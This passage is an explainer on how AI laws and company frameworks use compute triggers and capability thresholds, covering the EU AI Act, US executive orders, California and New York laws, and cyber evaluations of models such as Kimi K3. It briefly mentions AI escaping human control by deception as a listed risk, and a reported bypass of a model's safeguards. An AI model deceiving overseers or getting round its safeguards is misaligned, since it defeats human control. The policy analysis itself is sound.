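# Capability thresholds and compute triggers in AI regulation

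## How AI rules decide which models they cover

Compute triggers and capability thresholds are two ways for a law to pick out the AI models that carry extra duties. A compute trigger applies duties once the amount of arithmetic used to train a model passes a set number. A capability threshold applies further duties or safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of ability, such as breaking into computer systems without human help. The US government put a compute trigger into an executive order in 2023, the European Union put one into its AI Act in 2024, and California and New York followed. The US order is no longer in force. The EU and California triggers are in force, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

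Regulators need a way to decide which AI models to cover because thousands exist and only a few may warrant costly scrutiny. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, EU developers of models in the top class must run and document adversarial tests (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on. Most models are small or do one narrow thing, so demanding all this of every developer would overload universities and small firms while adding very little safety. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI legislation, reproduces the statute in which California's legislators set the aim of following the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier."

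A threshold can determine which developers are regulated at all, which models must be tested for dangerous abilities, and which safeguards follow from the test results, such as tighter security or a delayed release.

Deciding which models a rule covers and deciding what safeguards they need call for different tests. A regulator has to settle scope early, ideally before training starts, using something a company can work out for itself. If the rule covers a harmless model by mistake, the developer has to do some extra paperwork. Decisions about safeguards come later, when there are results to examine, and a mistake can put a dangerous model on the market or keep a useful one off it. Much of the dispute between supporters of compute thresholds and supporters of capability thresholds comes from treating the two decisions as one. Critics who say training compute is a poor guide to danger are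 usually thinking about safeguards, while supporters who say it is easy to count and known in advance are usually thinking about scope, so both can be right. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds a similar view emerging in the research literature, that compute thresholds are useful for pre-screening but cannot make up a whole regulatory regime.

### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, which are sums on numbers with a decimal point). It is a total, like the distance on an odometer, and not a speed. For a large language model two quantities mostly determine it. One is the number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. The other is the number of tokens, the word fragments that make up the training text. The usual estimate, which the European Commission's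 *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give for certain large models, is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is roughly the number of arithmetic operations that training performs per parameter for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, go into making the prediction, and about four go into working out how to correct the error. The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter on every token. For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, using the full parameter count overestimates the training compute.

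Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 63% of the EU's threshold of 10^25 and about 6% of the 10^26 threshold that California and New York use. A model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens comes to about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is nearly four times the EU threshold but well below the two states' threshold. Its developer would have to train it on about 41 trillion tokens to pass 10^26.

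A developer can also calculate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they actually reached. In one example, the European Commission assumes that an H100, a widely used AI chip, runs at half its peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second during training. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, or a little over three weeks on 10,000 chips. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take the same 10,000 chips almost eight months.

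Neither sum gives the legal figure, because the laws count more than the first big training run. California and New York add any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material changes the developer makes. In the EU, developers should generally include all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer privately generates 100 artificial training examples and keeps the best 10, the computation used to generate all 100 counts. Computation used for safety tests or failed experiments does not count, nor does the computation used to train a larger "parent" model whose outputs the developer used to teach a smaller one. The 70-billion-parameter model above would cross 10^25 if its developer used another 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning and private artificial data.

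The Commission accepts compute estimates that are accurate to within 30%. It also depends on developers for these estimates. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that neither the EU nor the US had set up an independent technical way to check the compute figures that companies report.

### The EU AI Act

The EU uses two compute thresholds. The lower one, 10^23 FLOP, comes from the Commission's guidelines and helps to show whether a model is a "general-purpose AI model", a classification that brings basic duties on documentation and copyright. This threshold is only indicative, so a model that can only transcribe speech does not qualify even at 10^24 FLOP. When the guidelines appeared in July 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 possibly above it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed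 a general purpose AI model or not*.

The higher number, 10^25 FLOP, is used to identify general-purpose models "with systemic risk", but the underlying legal test is capability. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP has them. Because the most advanced models keep improving, the Commission does not treat the standard as a fixed level of ability.

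A developer must estimate its compute before the main training run begins, and notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the compute threshold. In the same notification, it can argue that the presumption is wrong for its model, using benchmark scores (results on standard tests) or forecasts of them. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the extra duties apply while the Commission considers the case. The Commission will not exempt a model on the grounds that safeguards make it safe enough. It considers that such a model still poses systemic risks, and that the safeguards are part of how the developer meets its duties.

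The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria include the number of parameters, the size of the data set and the kinds of input and output the model handles, according to *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months.

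The EU compute threshold determines which developers face the heavier duties and, because those duties include evaluating the model, which models need testing. It has very little effect on which safeguards a model needs. A model subject to these duties needs adequate cybersecurity and some way of reducing its risks, but how much of either depends on the risks its developer finds.

These duties have applied since August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who break them. The Act requires the Commission to change the 10^25 figure when necessary to keep up with the technology. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update although experts and EU governments had urged one. The consolidated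 text of 27 July 2026 still uses 10^25.

### The revoked US order

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, also started with capability. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, broadly trained model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health (Federal Register, 2023). The examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control by deception. As in the EU, a model could meet the definition even if it had safeguards.

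A definition like that is hard to apply to a model nobody has tested yet. The order directed the Commerce Secretary to define technical conditions for reporting. Until those were ready, the reporting rules covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA.

The compute threshold determined only which models the order covered. Companies with models above it had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the finished model, how they protected it, and how it had performed in red-team tests (attempts by testers to find dangerous flaws). The order set no pass mark for those tests and required no safeguards based on the results. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to The White House's *House Document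 119-28* (2025). Executive Order 14409, issued in 2026, instead selects models by their cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 according to the National Law Review, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers cannot argue that a model above this threshold should be exempt, and the state cannot designate a model below it as a frontier model. Anyone who trains or starts to train a frontier model is a "frontier developer" and must publish basic facts about the model at release and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

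California also applies a second test, based on company size. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, must also publish and follow a safety framework, and must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk whenever they release a new frontier model. A company with $100 million in revenue that trained a model using 2 × 10^26 operations would still be covered because of the compute it used, but it would not have to give the public a risk assessment.

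SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe the capability thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risk and the measures it applies when a model reaches them, but lets the developer choose both. If a developer violates its own framework, California's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that sets a demanding threshold therefore takes on more legal exposure than one that sets a vague threshold.

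By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, including the 10^26 figure. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These criteria make sense for deciding which models a law covers, though they would be odd for choosing safeguards.

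New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now works in nearly the same way. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended text, has the same 10^26 definition and $500 million test as California's law, and it also relies on thresholds that developers set for themselves. The original also used compute to identify large developers, but the amendment replaced that test with one based on revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York is stricter on some points, giving developers 72 hours to report an incident and setting penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The Act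 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to its entry in the state's legal code, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

### Capability evaluations and capability thresholds

The thresholds in those company frameworks depend on capability evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. For example, testers might set up 40 programs on an isolated network, each with one known security flaw, then give a model ordinary hacking tools and ask it to break in. If it succeeds on 26 of them, its score is 65%.

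A model's score on a capability test has no consequences until somebody attaches them. A capability threshold does this by naming a level of ability and what follows from reaching it. For example, if a model can break into well-defended systems without expert help, the developer may be allowed to offer it only to customers it has vetted. A test score doesn't by itself show whether a model has reached that level. A model that breaks into 26 prepared targets may or may not be able to break into a bank, so either an expert has to decide or the rule has to set a passing score in advance.

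The score also depends on elicitation, which means testers' efforts to draw out the model's best performance through prompts, tools or further training. With one attempt per program and no tools, the same model might have scored five. A model has no score until someone runs the test, so a rule based on scores still needs another way to decide who has to run it.

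## The case for tying obligations to measured capabilities

The argument for capability thresholds is that a model's potential for harm depends on what it can do, or what somebody can do with it, and training compute is at best a clue to that. Suppose one developer spends 3 × 10^24 FLOP on a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and another spends 2 × 10^26 on a model that turns out to be mediocre at everything dangerous. A compute trigger set at 10^25 would cover the second model and miss the first. A rule based on test results would cover the first and not the second, so the cost of safeguards would fall on the developer whose model needs them.

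Test results also help to show which safeguards a model needs. A model that can guide a beginner through making a pathogen needs filters on biology questions, while one that can break into company networks may need restricted access. Both models could have used the same amount of training compute, so a compute total would not show which safeguard each one needs. A model's abilities can also change after it first appears. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, completed a simulated cyberattack that no model had finished before. UK AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates of what frontier AI can do.

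This case assumes that somebody can measure a dangerous capability before it does damage, and will act on the result. AI companies, government testing institutes and, since June 2026, US security agencies have all taken on some of that work.

### Company frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. The basic promise is that if a model can do X, the company will put safeguard Y in place. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

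One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, covers models that could help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree make and deploy a known chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. To see whether Mythos Preview had this ability, Anthropic used expert red-teaming, automated tests and "uplift" trials, which compare how people perform with and without a model's help. A model that reaches the threshold gets protections called ASL-3, which include classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous content), access controls, rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards, and security against theft of the model. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached this threshold, so it gave the model the same ASL-3 protections as an earlier model, Opus 4.8.

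The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar "High" threshold for models that could help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases such a model. In July 2025, it tested ChatGPT agent on biology questions and laboratory troubleshooting. It found no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold but applied the High safeguards as a precaution. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also sets an alert level below each "critical capability level" as an early warning. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert level for cyberattacks in hacking tests, and Google responded by planning more frequent testing and faster work on safeguards.

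A company can make the right decision at a capability threshold and still fail to carry it out. Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on its contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which drew on a risk report Anthropic published in August.

Anthropic has found its higher thresholds much harder to apply. The next one for chemical and biological weapons covers models that could replace the few world-class specialists needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not reach this threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic also judged that Mythos 5.1 did not reach the threshold, again with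 some uncertainty. MCNAIR's outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination*, noted that the human tests behind that judgment may have involved fewer than ten experts.

Anthropic has quantified its threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. In the company's example, compute and efficiency each normally improve by a factor of 3 in a year, for a combined factor of 9. At double the speed, two years of gains would occur in one, for a combined factor of 81 (9 × 9). Anthropic revised its definition of this threshold three times between February and July 2026 and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize."

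### Anthropic's dropped pause commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, the framework's largest revision, removed that language on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now lists the protections it plans to maintain whatever its rivals do. It also recommends stronger protections for the whole industry, but does not promise to adopt them alone. These include security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing a model.

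Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests could not settle whether models had passed some thresholds, which left it with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company could not meet some of the highest requirements by itself. Anthropic argued that the world might end up less safe if it paused while less careful developers carried on. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

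The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organization GovAI, worried that Anthropic was now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks and that other companies would use the change as an excuse. But they noted that the old policy already had an escape clause for cases where competitors did not take similar precautions, and on balance they preferred honesty about this to a promise Anthropic would not keep.

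Some conditional promises to delay remain. Anthropic says it will hold back a model that crosses the AI research threshold if it has a clear lead over competitors and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also says it will delay such a model if every competitor near that level has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker.

Supporters of capability-based law see the episode as a reason to take the decision away from companies. A legal duty would bind competitors at the same time, which deals with Anthropic's main complaint. It could also help with a problem that Williams and Freund describe, that a company has a reason to find its model hasn't crossed a threshold when crossing it triggers expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic would like third parties to decide which developers must make a safety case and whether that case is good enough. But its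 own rules require outside review in only two situations: when a model crosses the AI research threshold and the company has withheld important parts of its risk report, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, asks for it. Anthropic has also tried outside review voluntarily. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used non-public material to review the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report.

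### What the government institutes test

UK AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), can measure models' capabilities without relying on companies' claims. The UK institute has tested frontier models since November 2023. In cybersecurity, it uses short exercises that isolate particular skills and "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a long attack on its own. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025, but UK AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

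Neither institute is a licensing authority. UK AISI began without statutory power to demand access to a model, and it tests unreleased models by agreement with their developers. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service, those agreements did not include other frontier companies or provide for public disclosure of the tests.

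The stated aim of UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is to offer data and promote a shared understanding of AI capabilities. The UK government says the report is not meant to recommend policy, so either side of the threshold debate can use its findings as evidence.

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released it on 16 July and planned to publish its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, by 27 July. Anyone with enough hardware can run a model whose weights are public, and the developer cannot take it back. The institutes published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

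They used two tests. ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets in turning each into a working attack. The other test, a cyber range called "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The institutes gave Kimi K3 ten attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens.

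| Model | ExploitBench score | Average step reached in "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|
| Leading US models | 76.2% | 28.5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 17 of 32 |
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | 11 of 32 |

GLM-5.2 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome on ExploitBench, running arbitrary code on the target, while the leading US models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 did complete the whole network attack once in ten attempts, compared with six and seven times for the two most reliable models in earlier tests.

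The institutes turned off the US models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had planted a way in. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it initial access.

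No duty followed from these results, because neither institute had a legal threshold to compare them with. Whether a duty applied would depend on where a government set the threshold. Kimi K3 would reach a threshold set at completing a simulated company attack even once, but would fall well below one set at the ability to run any code on a V8 target. The institutes published a week after Kimi K3's release and four days before the deadline for publishing its weights, so a law that required safeguards before release would have needed an earlier test.

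### Executive Order 14409

The US government came closest to a pure capability threshold in 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and its hacking abilities in April. The announcement prompted an executive order in June, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress. President Trump had planned to sign an earlier version in May but postponed it, reportedly after technology executives objected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it, while some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order set the period at 30 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

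Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, contains no compute figure (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It directs agencies to develop a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities and to decide what level makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes the designation after consulting other officials. Developers can then volunteer to give the government early access and to work with it to choose which trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, get the model next. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or government approval before release.

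Ten days later, before those tests were due, the Commerce Department used a different power to order Anthropic, by letter, to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought the likely legal basis, export control law, was plausible but untested, because nobody had enforced it against access to an AI model before.

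The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the models were. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could produce a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method exposed only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. If so, the action departed from the main principle behind capability thresholds, which is that equally dangerous models should face the same duties.

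Before Commerce relaxed the restrictions, OpenAI limited its 26 June release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad release. The Center for American Progress argues that these steps amount to a licensing system, because a company that has watched the government shut down a competitor's models cannot treat a request as optional. The administration's clearest formal answer is the order's clause against licensing. But that clause limits only what the order authorizes, and the Commerce Department did not need the order to act against Anthropic.

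### The unpublished framework

The administration finished its voluntary testing framework at the start of August. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that a White House official did not say what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House also would not disclose who had seen the framework.

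In September, a coalition of groups from the left and right called for the framework to be published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) objected that large companies had seen the rules while open-source developers were mostly left out. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents, and the government released 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) says these pages revealed the framework only "very partly". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government later refused to produce key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit.

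There is a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret, because attackers could learn from a published set what to look for, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. The case for keeping the general criteria secret, or the list of who may see them, seems weaker. A developer outside the early discussions cannot work out in advance whether the government will designate its model. It can ask, but the order requires the government to share its assessments only "as appropriate".

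The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the order for letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess models independently, though the government would still make the final decision. This would add time and cost, but the centers already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* instead proposes that Congress give CAISI the lead role in evaluation.

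Shortly before Commerce's letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for the government to have a stronger power, the ability to block a model that independent assessors found unacceptably risky, with protections against political favoritism. The existing order provides for neither independent assessors nor a power to block models. The Congressional Research Service warns that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part.

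## The case for keeping training compute as the first test

A compute trigger, unlike a voluntary scheme, covers developers whether or not they want to take part. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) make a detailed case for such triggers. They describe a chain in which more compute tends to lower a model's loss (its average error in predicting text), lower loss tends to bring more ability, and more ability tends to bring more risk. They call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" because each of these relationships is imprecise. Some abilities have jumped suddenly as loss fell, and a few have got worse for a while. Risk also depends on how many people want to do harm and how well society can defend itself.

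The advantages of training compute as a first test are mostly practical. A developer can easily calculate it from the model's design or from hardware records. It can also estimate the figure before training starts, because a run on tens of thousands of chips has to be planned, and this leaves time to protect the model from theft during training. A developer that cuts compute to stay under a threshold while using the same methods gets a weaker model, whereas it might be able to lower a benchmark score with almost no loss of real ability. Compute also rises with spending. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 rental prices, the chips for a final run cost about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million at 10^26, which is more than most universities and start-ups can afford.

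They add that outsiders can check the figure, because a cloud provider can see how much computing a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. That advantage is still mostly theoretical, as neither the EU nor the US has set up an independent technical check.

Because training compute is a crude measure, Heim and Koessler would attach only fairly light duties to it, such as notifying the regulator, testing the model and assessing its risks. A developer might also have to take some security precautions, but could drop them if the tests showed they were unnecessary. Capability evaluations would then determine the lasting safeguards. Other laws already work this way, such as the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to society. A user count that high justifies an assessment, although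 it doesn't prove that the platform is harmful.

### Why compute comes before testing

*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an autumn 2024 article in Transformer, points out that without an initial rule for who must test, every new model would need expensive tests, which large companies could afford but many start-ups could not. Suppose developers release 2,000 models in a year and testing each one thoroughly costs $100,000. Testing them all would cost $200 million, while testing only the 20 that used the most compute would cost $2 million.

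This argument shows that regulators need some filter, but it doesn't by itself show that the filter should be compute. They could instead use a developer's spending, the number of users or a quick automated benchmark. Transformer replies that spending and user numbers track performance less closely than compute does, and that many alternatives are available only after release. Benchmarks are a more serious rival, but Heim and Koessler object that tests that are easy to run are also easy to game. Executive Order 14409 has no compute figure and avoids the problem by relying on volunteers.

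The other argument for putting compute first is timing. Developers can't test a model until it is at least partly trained, so test results come too late to decide how to secure the start of a training run. They may also come after the company has started using the model internally. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems as increasingly used, out of public view, to build the next version of themselves. A rule that required tests only before public release would not cover this internal use.

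Developers can estimate training compute when they plan a run, but the warning this gives regulators is getting shorter. A 10^26 FLOP run that would take almost eight months on 10,000 H100 chips would take about 23 days on 100,000. Regulators who want time to prepare therefore need to hear about a run when it is planned, not just when it crosses the threshold.

### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so a fixed number gradually stops matching the level of ability that legislators had in mind. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, the time until a tenth of the compute is enough is:

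years = log(10) ÷ log(r)

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, cites research which found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, and an ability that took 10^26 FLOP would take 10^25 after about two and a half years. Anthropic's safety framework treats a threefold yearly gain in efficiency as normal, which would shorten the time for that tenfold drop to 2.1 years. If efficiency gains came twice as fast, at ninefold a year, the drop would take little more than one year.

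The nine-month estimate is also old. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. That doesn't translate directly into an efficiency rate, because bigger training runs also lower loss, but it makes the slower rates look less reliable.

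The usual reply is that regulators can update the threshold. Heim and Koessler agree that they should, but show that it isn't obvious whether to raise or lower it. Lowering it would keep the rule tied to the same level of ability, but would also bring in smaller companies, because chips are getting cheaper too. They cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. Combined with the nine-month figure, this means that an ability whose final training run cost $70 million could be reached for only about $3 million two and a half years later.

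Raising the compute threshold would keep the rule focused on the few largest developers. Transformer favors this for catching dangerous abilities when they first appear. If tests at one level of compute find nothing worrying, the regulator can raise the threshold and test the next generation. This doesn't work for older dangerous abilities that now take little compute to reproduce, and for those a regulator would need a lower threshold or a different kind of rule. Heim and Koessler also describe a threshold that moves automatically, for example by staying at a tenth of the highest training compute used for any model. An automatic rule would at least avoid delays like the EU's.

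### Reasoning models, distillation and tools

Sara Hooker, then head of the research group Cohere For AI, criticized compute thresholds in a 2024 essay. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarizes her argument that better data, fine-tuning and new designs can raise a model's ability without much more compute, and that a model's danger also depends on how people use it. One of its examples is Llama-3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion.

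That example compares model size, not training compute, and a small model can use a lot of compute if its developer trains it on enough text. Heim and Koessler also thought Hooker had misjudged the purpose of a threshold. A first filter has to catch the most capable models, even if it ranks small ones incorrectly. In 2024, Transformer could still report that frontier language models had consistently been those with the most training compute.

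Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, weakened this reply. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that lawmakers were relying on ever-larger pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) while AI companies were turning to other methods. Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind then set out three problems with adding up FLOP.

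Some kinds of training raise ability much more than others. OpenAI's o1 was probably its earlier GPT-4o model with extra reasoning training, and at its high setting it also reasoned for longer before answering. It scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, the scores were 95% and 50%. Epoch AI estimated that the extra training used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining, and that the same amount of additional pretraining would have made very little difference. A developer that used reasoning training to go from 9 × 10^24 to 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP would have a far better model and still be under the EU threshold.

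Reasoning training, which comes later, may be much less efficient than pretraining. During pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token. In reinforcement learning, it may write thousands or millions of tokens before it gets feedback on whether its answer was right, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. A FLOP total can understate the ability of a model given a small amount of reasoning training, but it might overstate the ability of one given a huge amount.

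Official totals can also leave out some of the compute developers use. In distillation, a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher." DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a teacher, 2 × 10^24 to generate training data from it and 5 × 10^24 to train the student. The EU would count only the last two towards the student's total, which at 7 × 10^24 is below the threshold. The European Commission could still designate the student, but California could not.

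The remaining problem Epoch AI raises is that a model can become more capable after training ends. OpenAI's o3 did much better with tools than without them, and Anthropic's Claude Code makes the underlying model far better at programming by connecting it to other software. Neither improvement requires more training compute.

OpenAI's figures have since made the objection stronger. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the company's pretraining results barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later training and the move to reasoning models. Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only pretraining compute, partly because fine-tuning usually used about 1% as much. They also expected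 that later training would not let models skip whole generations. This part of their case is now weak, and the EU and the two US states were right to count later training as well.

Supporters of compute triggers have answers, but these complicate the rule. Transformer suggests counting the compute used for reinforcement learning, or even for answering questions. It also points to SB 1047, a California bill from 2024, some versions of which covered models that passed a compute or cost threshold or had similar capabilities to models that did. Transformer admits this is "a bit of a fudge." A similar-capability clause also brings back the problem that compute was supposed to solve, because a developer below the threshold has to run tests to find out whether the clause applies.

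Epoch AI doubts that changing the compute threshold will be enough, because training methods are changing and nobody understands well how they combine. But it doesn't recommend giving up on compute. It expects the most advanced abilities to keep appearing among the developers that use the most compute, which would be enough for a filter for finding new dangers. To catch a small distilled model, a regulator would also need something like the European Commission's power to designate models.

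### Using compute less, or measuring something else

When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, he questioned whether cost and compute should decide which models to regulate. The expert report on frontier AI that followed in 2025 recommended using compute, if at all, as an initial filter that takes little effort to apply. SB 53 came close to that position by combining a compute trigger with a revenue test.

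OpenAI has proposed measuring something closer to ability. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. The proposed measure came from *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published eight days earlier.

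Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen in training. For each token, the tester notes the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Then:

log-perplexity = the average of −ln(probability)

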